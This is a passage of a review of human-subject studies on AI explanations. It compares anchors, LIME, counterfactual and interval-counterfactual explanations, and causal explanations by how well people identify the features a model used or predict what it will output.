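Other comparisons also give conflicting results. According to Bin Rawshan and colleagues, one large study found decision trees easier to interpret than logistic regression, which is a weighted sum, while a study in which people edited texts found some benefit from linear weights. They conclude that the better form depends on the task and the data.

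### Recognising the features in an explanation

Understanding a model can also mean something less demanding than predicting its output, such as knowing which features it used. An online experiment with 280 people compared LIME, anchors and counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have led to a different prediction. The models predicted obesity or the risk that a defendant would reoffend. Participants saw a prediction with one type of explanation, or none, and picked from a list the features they thought the model had used.

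For obesity, about 90% of the features that a typical participant picked when shown an anchor were in the explanation. The figure was a little over 50% with LIME and about 30% with counterfactuals, which was no better than with no explanation. This is a good result for anchors, but the experiment tested whether people could repeat an explanation, not whether they could predict the model's output. A participant who correctly repeats "age between 23 and 26" may still not know what the model would predict for someone aged 40.

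How well participants said they understood the model was unrelated to how well they picked the features, which agrees with Hase and Bansal's result for ratings. When the researchers asked the group without explanations what was good or bad about the explanation, some people didn't seem to notice that they hadn't received one.

Half of the people who saw explanations saw them as charts. The chart for an anchor had one bar per condition, whose length showed how much that condition raised the confidence in the prediction. In one example, family history alone gave 50%, adding an age range gave 71%, and adding a lack of exercise gave 90%. This makes a rule look like a list of scores and brings back an old problem, because the lengths depend on the order of the conditions. For a model that needs both "not" and "bad", the first word raises the precision from 1/4 to 1/2 and the second raises it to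 1. The second increase is twice as large as the first, whichever word comes second.

### What people say about explanations

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people who made loan decisions with the help of AI reported understanding counterfactual explanations less well than feature-based ones. In written comments, 12 participants called rule-based explanations useful and easy to understand, 8 found feature-based ones helpful, and 6 said the same of counterfactuals. One participant said that the explanation made the decision easy but wasn't sure whether the explanation was reliable.

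Small differences in form may matter as much as the choice between scores and rules. Goedhart, Birbil and Faisal (2026) had the same people use importance scores, two kinds of counterfactuals and no explanation at all. A point counterfactual gives a single value for a changed feature, such as an income of 32,000, while an interval counterfactual gives a range. The interval version did best. Like an anchor with a numerical condition, it gives people a region of inputs where they know what the model will do, rather than one more example.

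### Interactions and causal graphs

None of these experiments directly tested whether people understood an interaction. Researchers could do so by explaining the positive label for "not a bad movie" and then asking what the model would predict without "not", without "bad" and without both. Someone who knows only that each word has a score of 0.5 can't tell AND from OR and would have to guess, while someone who sees both minimal contrastive subsets, {"not"} and {"bad"}, could get the first two questions right. Overall accuracy on random changes to the input, like Hase and Bansal's, can hide this difference because most changes don't test it.

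In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) did include interactions between features in a study of what people want from explanations. Their cards covered twelve kinds of information, which also included feature importance, decision rules and decision trees. In interviews, 32 people without technical training selected and sorted the cards for four tasks in health, safety, finance and education. The twelve kinds had to be understandable without technical knowledge, and causal graphs weren't among them.

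Interviews like these can show which explanations people find relevant and why. People may want one kind of explanation to check a decision for bias and another to learn how to get a better result. But choosing a card is different from using it to predict a model's output. The studies that measured both how people rate explanations and how well they perform with them found little connection between the two.

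Causal explanations may suit people. Jin and colleagues cite Tim Miller's review of research in philosophy and the social sciences, which found that people prefer simple explanations that select a few causes. People also tend to ask why one thing happened instead of another. A full causal graph shows causes but doesn't select the few that matter for a particular question.

In 2020, Prashan Madumal and colleagues used a structural causal model, which is built on a causal graph, to explain the behaviour of agents that had learnt to play the strategy game StarCraft II. The system answered questions about an agent's action by working out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. In a study with 120 participants, people who received these explanations predicted the agents' behaviour better than people who received simpler ones. But the participants read short answers derived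 from the graph, so the result supports causal explanations more than it supports showing people a graph.

No experiment described here gave people sufficient subsets for some predictions and causal graphs for others. Students applied an anchor in 4 to 19 seconds, whereas even a trained reader needs an hour or two to understand an attribution graph. But the tasks are hardly comparable, since the students only had to predict an output and the reader of the graph wants to know how the model computed it. A fair test would ask both groups the same questions, including what happens when someone intervenes on an intermediate step, which people can't answer from a subset of input features.
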